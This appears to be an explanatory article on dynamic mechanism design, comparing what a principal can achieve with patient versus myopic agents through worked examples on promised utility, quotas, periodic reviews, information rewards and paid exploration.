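# Patient and myopic agents in dynamic mechanism design: how an agent's impatience changes what a principal can achieve

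## What principals, agents and discount factors are

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how one party, the principal, should set rules for another, the agent, who knows or does things the principal cannot see. The principal may be an employer, a seller, a regulator or a planner. Much of the classical theory covers a single encounter, such as one auction. Dynamic mechanism design extends it to lasting relationships, in which the agent keeps learning new information and the principal can let today's treatment depend on what happened before. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey for the 2015 World Congress of the Econometric Society, Pavan names trade, employment, regulation, taxation and finance as areas where such long-term contracts matter.

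In a long relationship, a principal has to consider how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose the principal could be paired with either of two agents who know the same things and want the same things in any given year. One weighs later years as heavily as the present one, while the other cares only about the present. With which agent can the principal achieve more?

*Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of a company that sets up a research group to develop technology for a product it will launch in five years. The company cannot easily observe research progress, so it manages the group through annual reports. In each report, the group says whether the past year's progress was satisfactory and whether it needs an intern, a full-time employee or nobody. The company then sets the group's pay and headcount for the year.

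Under the natural plan, the company raises pay after reports of satisfactory progress and allows hiring only after reports of unsatisfactory progress. If the members care only about their total compensation, they will report satisfactory progress every year, whatever happened, and the company will overpay while the product suffers. A bonus that depends on the product's success gives a struggling group a reason to admit trouble and get help. But it also gives a thriving group a reason to claim trouble, because extra workers make the bonus more likely and the company pays their wages. Zhang and Conitzer consider several other fixes, such as allowing only an intern at first and a permanent job if the next report improves, and conclude that we can't tell by intuition which combination of rules is best.

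The bonus influences a group in year one only if the group already cares about year five. A group that cares only about this year's pay will ignore the bonus, and it will also never accept a year of low pay to mislead the company and profit later.

### The model, period by period

Zhang and Conitzer's general model has the same shape as the example. The relationship runs for a fixed number of periods, the horizon. In each period:

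1. The world is in some state, which only the agent sees. In the example, the state is how the research is going and whether the group is short of people.
2. The agent reports a state, truthfully or not.
3. The principal takes an action, such as permitting a new hire, and collects a payment from the agent. A negative payment means that the principal pays the agent.
4. Each side draws a value from the action, given the true state. The two sides' values may coincide, conflict or have nothing to do with each other.
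5. Chance selects the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. These probabilities are the transitions: a hire this year may make good progress likelier next year.

A mechanism is a rule that sets the action (or a lottery over actions) and the payment for each combination of current report and past history. A history-dependent mechanism uses past reports and actions. For example, the company might trust a group less after four glowing reports in a row. A memoryless mechanism uses only the date and the current report.

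The principal announces the mechanism before the first period and cannot change it afterwards. The ability to bind oneself is called commitment, and it is a substantial assumption. In their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) assume a contract that covers the whole relationship. They point out that when the agent has private information, no sequence of short-term contracts can reproduce the best long-term one.

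In Pavan's model, the principal is a seller, the state is the buyer's current value for each unit of the good, and the action is the quantity sold. In other models, the agent takes hidden actions, such as effort, and the principal has to make it worthwhile for the agent to obey as well as to be honest. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021), the principal commits to a rule for sending signals about something the agent cannot see, and the agent then chooses the action.

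Economists judge a mechanism by comparing it with the first-best, which is what the principal could achieve if the agent's information and actions were visible. *Dynamic PES with MPEC* (2026), which models a principal who pays an agent to improve the environment, computes the first-best by removing the incentive constraints, letting the principal order any schedule of effort, and having the principal reimburse the cost of that effort. When both sides discount equally, first-best effort in that model is much higher than the effort the principal can induce without such control. Another benchmark is the naive mechanism, in which the principal ignores incentives and uses the plan that would be best if the agent always told the truth. The company's first plan for its research group was a naive mechanism.

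### How the discount factor works

The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the agent's value in each period, p₁, p₂ and so on for the payments, and E for an average over everything that chance may bring. The agent then ranks mechanisms, and ways of responding to them, by

U = E[(v₁ − p₁) + δ(v₂ − p₂) + δ²(v₃ − p₃) + …].

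When δ = 1, this is the plain sum of all the payoffs, and the agent is fully patient. When δ = 0, only the first term remains, and the agent is myopic: in each period, it counts only that period's payoff. Agents with δ between 0 and 1 are impatient to some degree.

The same sum can be written recursively. The agent's payoff from any period on equals that period's payoff plus δ times the payoff the agent expects from the next period on. That expected future payoff is the agent's promised utility. A principal can raise or lower it in response to a report, which gives the principal a second way to reward the agent besides today's pay. A myopic agent gives promised utility no weight.

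Suppose the research group receives its bonus of 100 in year five, four years after the first report. The table gives the bonus's value to the group in year one. It also gives the sum of the weights on all five years, which Zuo (2026) calls the agent's effective discounted time horizon in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*.

| Agent's δ | Value in year one of 100 in year five | Effective length of a five-year relationship |
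|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 65.6 | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 years |
| 0 | 0 | 1 year |

Models in continuous time use a discount rate instead, and a higher rate means less patience. In the discounted-utility model, a rate of ρ per period corresponds to δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 25% a year gives a discount factor of 0.8. Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937, and *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews it.

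The principal has a discount factor too. In Pavan's model and in Bergemann and Välimäki's, all parties share the same discount factor, δ. This simplifies the mathematics but makes it hard to compare agents with different levels of patience, because lowering δ also makes the principal less patient. A fair comparison varies the agent's patience while holding the principal's fixed. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* allows this by using separate discount factors, and in Zuo's model the buyer discounts but the seller does not.

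### Telling the truth and staying in

A mechanism is incentive compatible if an agent who discounts future payoffs at their own rate cannot gain from misreporting or disobeying. Whether a mechanism meets this condition depends on δ.

For a patient agent, one comparison over the whole relationship is enough. Let a reporting strategy r be a complete plan of what to report in each state after each history. The mechanism is incentive compatible if

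U(truth) ≥ U(r) for every reporting strategy r,

with both sides measured at the start. The plan r already covers the later years, so any lie that would pay in year four, in circumstances that can actually arise, counts in the comparison made in year one. The same test works for an impatient agent with δ above zero, once the sums include the discounting.

For a myopic agent the test fails, as Zhang and Conitzer note. The sum at the start gives no weight to year four, so it cannot rule out a lie in year four. The condition has to hold afresh in every period. If u(s′ | h, s) is the agent's expected payoff in the current period from reporting s′ when the true state is s and the history is h, then incentive compatibility means

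u(s | h, s) ≥ u(s′ | h, s) for every history h, state s and false report s′.

Zhang and Conitzer restrict the comparison to present and future lies. If it also covered past lies, the agent could "choose" a more convenient past, and the requirement would be unrealistically strict.

A mechanism may pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that admitting trouble costs the research group 10 in pay this year and brings it help worth 15 next year. The group does at least as well by admitting trouble if 15δ is at least 10, which means δ is at least two-thirds, so a patient group admits trouble and a myopic one denies it. Now suppose that pay is the same whatever the group reports, but a report of trouble still brings an extra employee next year. A patient group then has a reason to invent trouble. A myopic group tells the truth, because it gains nothing this year by lying and, by the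 usual convention, an indifferent agent is truthful.

The agent must also be willing to take part. Zhang and Conitzer set the value of staying out at zero and distinguish two participation constraints. The overall constraint requires the whole relationship to be worth at least zero to the agent at the start. The dynamic constraint also requires what remains of the relationship to be worth at least zero at every later point, so that the agent never wants to leave. Without either constraint, a principal who values payments could charge without limit. Even under the dynamic constraint, a patient agent will accept a bad year if later years make up for the loss, but each year must be worth at least zero by itself to a myopic agent.

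In Pavan's model, the buyer decides in the first period whether to participate and cannot leave after joining. Pavan remarks that this is less restrictive than it sounds if the buyer has enough money, because the seller can then time the payments so that the buyer always prefers to stay. The right to leave matters more when the buyer and seller differ in patience. Zuo points out that a seller who does not discount could lend the buyer a dollar in the first round and collect a much larger sum in the last, on terms both would welcome. The gains from such loans can be infinite, so Zuo prevents them by letting the buyer drop out at any round.

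The revelation principle lets theorists concentrate on mechanisms that induce honesty, even though real agents lie. If the principal can predict how an agent will lie under some mechanism, the principal can commit to a new one that takes a true report and produces the outcome the lie would have produced, so the agent gains nothing by lying. Bergemann and Välimäki rely on Roger Myerson's 1986 version for dynamic settings. This simplification depends on commitment, and *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) explains that it is lost when the principal can commit only to short-term contracts.

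### What a low discount factor can stand for

A low δ sometimes reflects an agent's character, but it can have other causes. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" to mean a preference for having utility sooner. They use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will arrive.

Discount factors can also differ because of access to credit. People who can borrow and save freely at the market rate will discount future payments at that rate, whatever their tastes, whereas people who cannot borrow may badly need the money now. Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2023), in *Implications of Unequal Discounting in Dynamic Contracting*, interpret a difference in discount factors as unequal access to capital markets.

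The relationship may also end early. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a standard formula that combines this risk with interest, δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the relationship ends after any period and r is the interest rate. With a 10% chance of ending and 5% interest, δ is about 0.86. But the risk of ending and the discounting of future payoffs are not always interchangeable. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. It treats the two factors separately and shows that its main result holds for any discount factor of the long-lived player, provided the game is likely enough to continue.

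Zhang and Conitzer observe that if staff turnover is so high that each researcher stays for only one year, the company in effect faces a myopic agent, even if every researcher plans ahead in their private life. *Slow persuasion* (2019) likewise treats a myopic agent and a sequence of short-lived agents as interchangeable. It also describes a setting in which patience makes no difference. The agent's choices there cannot affect how the state evolves, and the principal responds only to the state, so even an agent who cares about the future does best by acting myopically.

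If the company may cancel the whole project, it has reason to discount the later years too, but if the researchers come and go or cannot borrow, only the agent's δ falls. These sources of impatience are distinct from present bias, which can make a person reverse a choice as its date draws near. A present-biased person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, yet take 100 today over 110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant δ does not reverse choices in this way.

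### Two answers

A principal can do better with a patient agent, because future rewards and penalties can then affect what the agent does now. But a principal can also do better with a myopic agent, because such an agent will not give up anything today to gain from misleading the principal later. Zhang and Conitzer observed both patterns in the same set of computer experiments, and described patient agents as "easier to cooperate with" and myopic agents as "easier to exploit".

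## Why a patient agent can be worth more: rewards promised for later

A promise of later treatment can sway a patient agent but not a myopic one, and it matters most when the principal has no other way to reward or punish. Someone in a hospital bed, for example, enjoys a nurse's attention whether or not the need is urgent, and the hospital does not charge for each call. Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, use this example to introduce the general problem of how a principal should ration something the agent always wants, when only the agent knows how much it is worth and money cannot change hands. The principal can influence the agent only by making later treatment depend on what the agent claims now.

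### One unit over two rounds

Suppose a good costs the principal 3 to supply. In each round the agent values it at 4 or 1, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The agent always wants the good and cannot pay for it. The principal cares about the agent's value minus the cost, so it wants to supply the good when it is worth 4, for a gain of 1, and withhold it when it is worth 1, because supplying it would mean a loss of 2.

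A myopic agent always claims a value of 4, so the principal learns nothing from the claim. Supplying a unit based on it yields 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 on average. The principal's best option is therefore to supply nothing, which yields 0.

Now suppose the relationship lasts two rounds, and the principal, who counts both rounds equally, offers the agent one unit to use in either. An agent who still has the unit in round two will use it whatever its value. A saved unit is therefore worth 2.5 on average in round two, or 2.5δ when viewed from round one. An agent whose first value is 4 uses the unit at once. An agent whose first value is 1 waits if 2.5δ is at least 1, which means δ is at least 0.4.

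- If δ is 0.4 or more, half the time the unit goes out in round one at a value of 4, and the principal gains 1. The other half of the time it goes out in round two at an average value of 2.5, and the principal loses 0.5. The offer is worth ½(1) + ½(−0.5) = 0.25.
- If δ is below 0.4, the agent takes the unit in round one regardless, and the offer is worth −0.5. The principal does better to withdraw it.

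The first-best is worth 1, or 0.5 in each round, so this simple offer takes the principal a quarter of the way there.

The offer is also more generous than necessary, since waiting is worth 2.5 to a fully patient agent when 1 would be enough. The principal can instead promise an agent who waits a 40% chance of a unit in round two. That promise is worth 1, so an agent with a low value is still willing to wait, and the principal risks the loss of 0.5 in only 40% of those cases. The principal's payoff rises to ½(1) + ½(0.4)(−0.5) = 0.4. Guo and Hörner make the same refinement in the two-round example they use to explain their mechanism.

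### Promised utility as a running balance

With more than two rounds, the principal has to keep track of promises already made. Guo and Hörner study a relationship that never ends. The good costs c, and the agent's value for it is either low (l) or high (h), with l < c < h. The principal has the same discount factor as the agent, commits to a mechanism, and never learns the true value, even afterwards. In the simplest version, each round's value is drawn independently and is h with probability q.

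In that version the principal needs to track only one number, the agent's promised utility, instead of the full history of reports. That also makes it a natural thing for an algorithm to store. Guo and Hörner measure this balance as an average per round. In the running example, a balance of 0 means the agent will never receive the good again, and a balance of 2.5 means the agent will receive it in every round. An agent who receives it exactly when it is worth 4 has a balance of 2.

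The principal has to honour the balance. Today's balance must equal (1 − δ) times what the agent expects to enjoy this round, plus δ times the balance the agent expects to carry into the next. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, an earlier version of the work, describe the best way to do this as a bank account. In each round the principal:

1. deducts a fixed fee of (1 − δ)q(h − l);
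2. deducts a further (1 − δ)l if the agent claims the unit;
3. pays interest on what remains, at a rate of 1/δ − 1.

With the example's numbers and δ = 0.9, the fixed fee is 0.15, the price of a unit is 0.10 and the interest rate is about 11%.

| Balance now | Next balance if the agent claims the unit | Next balance if the agent forgoes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
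| 2.0 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| 2.3 | 2.28 | 2.39 |

The price keeps the agent honest. Because the current round has a weight of 0.1, a unit that the agent values at 1 is worth exactly its price of 0.10, so the agent is willing to forgo it. A unit valued at 4 is worth four times its price, so the agent claims it. A higher price would also deter false claims, but it would make the balance swing more widely, which Guo and Hörner show hurts the principal. The fixed fee charges the agent in advance for the chance to buy at 0.10 a unit that is worth 0.40 half the time.

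So the relationship begins with an efficient phase, in which the agent receives the good exactly when its value is high. Guo and Hörner point out that the agent will never value the good more than it does then, so there is no better time to fulfill part of the promise.

But this phase cannot last forever. Below a balance of 1.5, the interest no longer covers the fixed fee, so the balance falls towards 0 even if the agent claims nothing. A long run of low values raises the balance to 2.5, where the principal can keep the promise only by supplying the good in every round. Both outcomes are permanent, with the agent either cut off or, in Guo and Hörner's word, "tenured".

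With the best opening balance, the odds of "never" against "always" are (c − l)/l to (h − c)/h. In the example, they are 2 to ¼, or 8 to 1, so the relationship ends in "never" eight times out of nine. These odds do not depend on the discount factor δ. Greater patience postpones the ending, because both fees are proportional to 1 − δ and the balance moves in smaller steps.

The principal gains a lot by postponing rewards. Guo and Hörner prove that the loss relative to the first-best shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − δ as the common discount factor δ approaches 1. In the example, if the principal opened the account at 1.5, the agent would receive the good only at a value of 4, when each 4 units of the agent's utility bring the principal 1. The principal would then get 0.375 a round for any common δ above one-half, which is three-quarters of the first-best of 0.5, compared with 0 from a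 myopic agent. The best opening balance is higher and gives the principal even more.

Promises also work less well when the agent's value tends to persist. An agent with a low value today then expects low values tomorrow, cares less about future units, and needs a larger promise to forgo the current one. In Guo and Hörner's two-round example, the good costs 2.25, the agent values it at 3 or 1, and nobody discounts. If the value has less than a 75% chance of staying the same, the principal gains by offering one unit over the two rounds. The refined promise raises that limit to six-sevenths, or about 86%, and above it the principal does best to supply nothing. If the value never changes, promising future units can't get the agent to report it truthfully, however patient the agent is.

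### Quotas

The offer of one unit over two rounds is the smallest case of a quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved how much quotas can achieve in general. They consider K repetitions of a decision that depends on people's private preferences, which are drawn independently each time. Each participant has to report each possible preference about as often as it would be expected to occur. In the example, the agent would have to claim a value of 4 in exactly half the rounds.

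An agent who makes a false claim then has one fewer true claim to make. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of two people who vote on an issue and may care about it weakly or strongly. In a single vote, both would claim to care strongly. If they vote on two decisions and may claim strong feelings on only one, each is in effect reporting which decision they care about more, and has no reason to lie.

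Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as K grows, participants do best by being as truthful as the quota allows, and every equilibrium approaches the payoffs of the target rule. The target rule must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off in expectation without making someone else worse off. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness and confirmed that the theorem holds.

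The remaining loss comes from luck. An agent who happens to have a high value in 60 rounds out of 100 must forgo ten of them, and an agent with only 40 will take ten units at a value of 1. In the running example, a fully patient agent with a quota of half the rounds gives the principal the following averages:

| Number of rounds | Principal's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.315 |
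| 100 | 0.440 |
| 1,000 | 0.481 |
| First-best | 0.5 |

A myopic agent would use up the same quota in the first half of the rounds, and the principal would lose an average of 0.25 per round, however many rounds there are.

Jackson and Sonnenschein observe that when decisions are made in sequence, discounting determines how many the principal can effectively link. Their result still holds if the participants, each with their own discount factor, are patient enough for the chosen number of decisions, K. The result assumes independent draws, which later work on quotas has replaced with a weaker condition. According to *Prior-free dynamic allocation* (2022), quota mechanisms still rely crucially on the state being ergodic, meaning that each value occurs in predictable proportions over the long run, wherever the process began. Without that predictability, the principal cannot use a quota to discipline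 the agent.

Quotas are simpler than Guo and Hörner's account but less efficient. A quota fixes the total number of units in advance, whereas the account lets the total depend on the agent's reports. As δ approaches 1, the loss under a quota shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts that loss by a factor of about three, while a loss proportional to 1 − δ would fall by a factor of ten.

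Some institutions use schemes of this kind. *Dynamic assignment without money* (2025) gives the examples of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which has used points to assign students to dormitories over their years of study, and the National Kidney Registry in the United States, which awards points to hospitals for what they contribute to its kidney exchange.

### Hidden effort and periodic reviews

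Patience can also help a principal who can pay the agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) considers an agent whose effort raises the chance of success in each period. The principal sees only success or failure. The agent dislikes risk and the principal does not mind it, so the efficient arrangement is a steady wage and fairly high effort. In a single period this fails, because an agent on a steady wage has no reason to work. The principal has to tie pay to success, which exposes the agent to luck and leaves both sides worse off than they could be.

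In a long relationship, the principal can use what Radner calls a review strategy. The principal pays the steady wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the count is below the average under efficient effort by more than an allowed margin, both sides return to the inferior one-period arrangement for some time before starting a new review phase. Otherwise, the next review phase begins immediately.

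The margin must be wide enough to allow for bad luck but too narrow to let the agent idle much. Over R periods, the typical effect of luck on the number of successes grows with the square root of R, so Radner lets the margin grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. Suppose that efficient effort succeeds half the time, and the margin is half of R raised to the power ¾. In a review of 100 periods, the typical swing from luck is 5 successes and the margin is about 16. In a review of 10,000 periods, the swing is 50 and the margin is 500. The longer review is even less likely to fail an agent who works properly, and it reduces the slack that an idle agent can exploit from 16% of the periods to 5%.

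Longer reviews push the penalty further into the future, so they work only if the agent is patient. Radner proves that a suitable review length can bring both sides' payoffs as close to the efficient payoffs as desired, as long as both discount factors are close enough to 1. The result does not require commitment, because each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

Reviews are not the best possible scheme, as Radner acknowledges. An agent who meets the target early can slack off until the review, and one who is too far behind to catch up will stop trying. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall. Hiding the running count from the agent might also improve a review. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that the gain from keeping performance records private is small when both sides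 are patient. Under a condition on how well the signals distinguish different kinds of misconduct, the remaining inefficiency shrinks with the same power of 1 − δ whether the records are private or everyone sees the signals.

Some relationships remain inefficient even when the parties are very patient. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership with imperfect monitoring in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however little the partners discount the future. The shortfall can disappear only if they do not discount at all. Unlike in Radner's earlier model, a poor result in a partnership does not show which side was at fault.

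### Information as the reward

A principal with no money or goods to offer may still have information that the agent will want. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, mentions a source who promises a media outlet further leaks in return for slanted coverage. In Ball's model, the principal is a sender who watches a changing state, and the agent is a receiver who chooses an action that both can see. The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher than the state by a fixed amount, β. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and that side's ideal action.

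A version with two periods shows how the reward works. In the second period, the sender tells the receiver the exact state if the receiver obeyed in the first, and tells the receiver nothing otherwise. Let v be the variance that remains in the receiver's estimate of the first state, ρ the strength of the link between the two states, and σ² the variance of the new shock in between. A receiver who hears nothing will face an expected loss of ρ²v + σ² in the second period. The receiver will therefore slant the first action by an amount b only if

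b² ≤ δ(ρ²v + σ²).

If σ = 2 and the receiver knows the first state exactly (v = 0), the sender can ask for a slant of 2 when δ = 1, 1 when δ = 0.25, and 0 when δ = 0. The sender can ask for a larger slant by withholding some information about the first state, since this raises v and makes tomorrow's information more valuable. But the receiver then chooses today's action less accurately, which hurts both sides.

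In the full model, time is continuous and the relationship has no end. If β is small enough, the sender gets the first-best by keeping the receiver fully informed and threatening to stop reporting after any disobedience. If β is larger, the sender starts by reporting the state with a delay, then shortens the delay until the reports are up to date. From then on, the receiver knows the current state but still slants every action by a fixed amount to keep getting reports as the state changes. This amount falls as the discount rate rises. In Ball's numerical example, β is 3 and the slant settles at 1, so the sender's loss at each moment is (3 − 1)² = 4. A myopic receiver would never slant the action, so the sender could do no better than reveal everything and lose 9 at each moment.

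### Whose patience is it?

These results make the principal and the agent patient together, as Pavan's model does, so some of the improvement might come from the principal's own patience. Guo and Hörner use one discount factor for both, which they justify by treating the principal as a social planner who counts the agent's utility as part of the goal. Ball also uses a single rate.

In Ball's two-period version, the sender's patience doesn't affect the result. The δ in the condition above is the receiver's discount factor, because the receiver has to decide whether tomorrow's information is worth a worse action today. The sender's discount factor only scales a second-period loss of β², which is the same whatever the sender does in the first period.

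Radner gives the two sides separate discount factors, and the theorem needs both to be high. The agent must be patient for the penalty to deter idleness. The principal must be patient partly because, without commitment, the principal is tempted to cut a review short once the agent has done well enough to coast. Keeping the principal patient and making the agent myopic isolates the role of the agent's patience. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) study long-lived players who face myopic opponents. Because these opponents do not care about the future, they always play a best response for the current period. In Radner's model, a principal with a myopic agent therefore never gets more than the one-period payoff, however patient the principal is.

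The two-round example allows the same comparison for every level of patience in between. The principal in that example does not discount, so only the agent's δ varies.

| Agent's δ | Principal's payoff from offering one unit over two rounds | Principal's payoff from the best mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

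When δ is 0.4 or more, the best mechanism offers the agent a unit in round two with probability 0.4/δ if the agent waits. When δ is between 0.2 and 0.4, even a guaranteed unit in round two is not enough to make the agent pass up a guaranteed unit in round one. The principal therefore offers the first-round unit with probability only 2.5δ and guarantees a second-round unit if the agent waits. When δ is 0.2 or less, the principal supplies nothing.

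A unit promised for round two costs the principal 0.5 on average, whatever the agent's discount factor δ, but it is worth 2.5δ to the agent when it decides whether to be honest. A more patient agent will therefore tell the truth for a smaller promise. For the same reason, deferred pay is expensive when the agent discounts more heavily than the principal.

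## Myopic agents who share the principal's goals: the loss and its remedies

The agent in Guo and Hörner's model wants the good even when it costs more than it is worth, and the principal uses promises to restrain it. When the agent and the principal put the same value on every outcome, this conflict disappears. A fully patient agent then wants what a principal who doesn't discount wants, so it tells the truth under the naive mechanism without any reward. A myopic agent may still lie, because it counts only the present part of their shared values.

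### Consume or invest

Suppose the relationship lasts two periods and the principal does not discount. In period 1 the state is H or L with equal probability, and only the agent sees it. The agent reports a state, and the principal then chooses one of two actions. "Consume" gives each side 1 immediately. "Invest" gives each side nothing in period 1, then 3 in period 2 if the state was H and nothing if it was L.

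The naive mechanism invests after a report of H and consumes after a report of L. If the reports are true, it yields ½(3) + ½(1) = 2, the first-best value.

A myopic agent sees a choice between 1 now and 0 now, whatever the state. It therefore always reports L, the principal always consumes, and the naive mechanism yields 1. The agent also gets 1 over the two periods instead of an average of 2, so it loses as much as the principal does.

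Without payments, the principal can vary only the probability of consuming after each report. Call these probabilities c(H) and c(L). They are also the myopic agent's payoffs from the two reports, since consuming is worth 1 now and investing is worth 0. Honesty in state H requires c(H) ≥ c(L), and honesty in state L requires c(L) ≥ c(H), so the two must equal a single number c. The principal then gets

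c(1) + (1 − c)(½ × 3) = 1.5 − 0.5c,

which is highest at c = 0. The best mechanism without payments always invests and yields 1.5. It ignores the agent's information, and the missing 0.5 is the cost of investing in state L, where consuming would have given 1.

A fee can recover that 0.5. If the agent must pay 1 whenever the principal consumes, reporting L gives the agent 1 − 1 = 0 now, the same as reporting H. By the usual convention, an indifferent agent tells the truth, so the outcomes are again worth 2 to the principal, who does not count the fee as revenue.

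If the agent is patient enough, no fee is needed. In state H, an agent with discount factor δ gets 3δ from telling the truth and 1 from lying, so it is honest if δ ≥ 1/3. In state L, it gets 1 from telling the truth and 0 from lying, so it is always honest. The naive mechanism therefore yields 2 when δ ≥ 1/3. When δ is lower, the agent still prefers to consume in both states, and the best mechanism without payments yields only 1.5.

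Even a little patience makes the fee more reliable. Any fee between 1 − 3δ and 1 keeps the agent honest. For a myopic agent, that range shrinks to exactly 1, and the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If δ is 0.1, a fee of 0.85 makes telling the truth strictly better than lying in both states, with payoffs of 0.3 against 0.15 in H and 0.15 against 0 in L.

Whether the fee is worth charging depends on how the principal values it. Zhang and Conitzer allow the principal to put any constant value on a unit of payment. The value is zero if the principal rewards the agent with "brownie points", and negative if the agent's payment is useless effort that the principal regrets. Suppose consuming requires paperwork that lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the principal counts this as an equal loss. The agent does the paperwork half the time, so the principal's payoff is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, no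 better than always investing. The same is true if the principal pays a bonus of 1 for each report of H and counts the full expense.

The loss is severe in this example because the agent's present payoffs are the same in both states, so the principal cannot infer the state from the agent's present preferences. In Zhang and Conitzer's randomly generated environments, where present payoffs do vary with the state, the best mechanism for a myopic agent recovered almost all of the loss without payments.

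### Paying agents to explore

A similar loss arises when a long-lived principal relies on a series of short-lived agents to learn which options are good. A shopper prefers a camera with many good reviews, while the retailer would like someone to buy and review the cameras that have none. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes the same problem in higher-stakes decisions, such as choosing a doctor or a hospital. A planner would balance exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (using the option that looks best so far), but people who choose for themselves lean towards exploitation. Like each person, the planner wants that person's choice to turn out well, but the planner also cares about what everyone who comes later will learn from it.

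The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which each option is called an arm and choosing an option is called pulling the arm. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) describes a version with payments. One agent arrives in each round, knows the results of all earlier pulls, and pulls one arm. Without payments, every agent pulls the myopic arm, which has the highest expected reward in that round. The principal values the sum of all agents' rewards, discounted by a factor of γ. If the myopic arm has an expected reward of x, and the principal prefers an arm with an expected reward of y, a payment of x − y is enough to change the agent's choice.

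The principal faces a trade-off between reward and money. Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, summarizes joint work with Peter Frazier, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg that describes this trade-off exactly. Let OPT be the expected discounted reward of a principal who could pull the arms directly. Suppose the principal will accept losing a fraction a of OPT and will spend at most a fraction b of OPT on payments. The principal can achieve this for every possible set of arms if and only if

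√a + √b ≥ √γ.

For a principal with γ = 0.9, the condition gives these guarantees:

| Payments, as a share of OPT | Guaranteed reward, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

The first payments raise the guarantee the most. Spending a tenth of OPT raises it by 50 percentage points, while the last ten points of reward cost half of OPT. In the University of Southern California article *Risky Business*, Concialdi (2015) reports that discounts worth 20% of a retailer's profit could guarantee its customers 80% satisfaction. Those figures fit the condition exactly when γ is 0.8. As γ approaches 1, the same spending guarantees only about 69%, because a more patient principal has more to lose from the agents' myopia.

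To reach these guarantees, the principal uses what Kempe calls a time-expanded policy. In each round, the principal lets the agent choose freely with probability p, and otherwise pays the agent to pull the arm that an optimal explorer would choose, given what the paid rounds have revealed. A retailer would offer each customer either no discount or one large enough to change what the customer buys.

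The proof first puts a price on money. Suppose the principal counts each unit paid as a loss of λ units of reward. A free round yields x, while a paid round yields y and costs x − y, so the average round is worth

px + (1 − p)[y − λ(x − y)].

This is at least y if p ≥ λ(1 − p), and the smallest such p is λ/(1 + λ). Free rounds then make up for the expense of paid ones, and each round is worth at least as much as the explorer's next pull. But the explorer advances only in the paid rounds. This delay has the same effect as lowering the explorer's discount factor from γ to

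η = (1 − p)γ/(1 − pγ).

Kempe and co-authors prove that the best achievable reward under η is at least (1 − γ)²/(1 − η)² times OPT. The principal recovers part of this loss because each stage of the slower exploration yields rewards for several rounds. Overall, the principal's reward minus λ times the payments is at least (1 − pγ) times OPT.

With a budget of b, the guaranteed share of OPT is the smallest value of 1 − γλ/(1 + λ) + λb over all λ. This minimum is 1 − (√γ − √b)², reached at 1 + λ = √(γ/b). The lost share a is therefore (√γ − √b)², so √a = √γ − √b, which is the boundary of the condition.

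A principal can't improve on this guarantee in general, because the trade-off is that bad for some sets of arms. The proof uses a family of cases called "Diamonds in the Rough". One arm safely pays 1 in every round. The supply of other, untried arms is endless. Nearly all of them are worthless, but a very rare one pays an enormous amount in every round. Suppose that an untried arm is worth 0.2 per round on average and γ is 0.9. A myopic agent compares 0.2 with 1 and pulls the safe arm. For the principal, pulling an untried arm adds an expected 0.2 to this round and every later one, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

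Without payments, the principal gets half of OPT. Constant exploration requires a payment of 0.8 in each round, or 40% of OPT. If the principal pays in half of the rounds, the payments total 20% of OPT and the reward is 75% of OPT. The condition guarantees 74.8% of OPT for that budget, so this example is close to the worst case.

Payments also have practical limits. Some agents may care more about money than others. Han and colleagues suggest that a professional photographer will be less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera at a discount. They extend the time-expanded policy to such agents and prove that better information about how much each agent values money never lowers the principal's guarantee. But they prove that payments fail if the principal sees only the agent's reward and not which arm produced it. For example, a funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist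 pursued an ambitious project or stumbled on the result.

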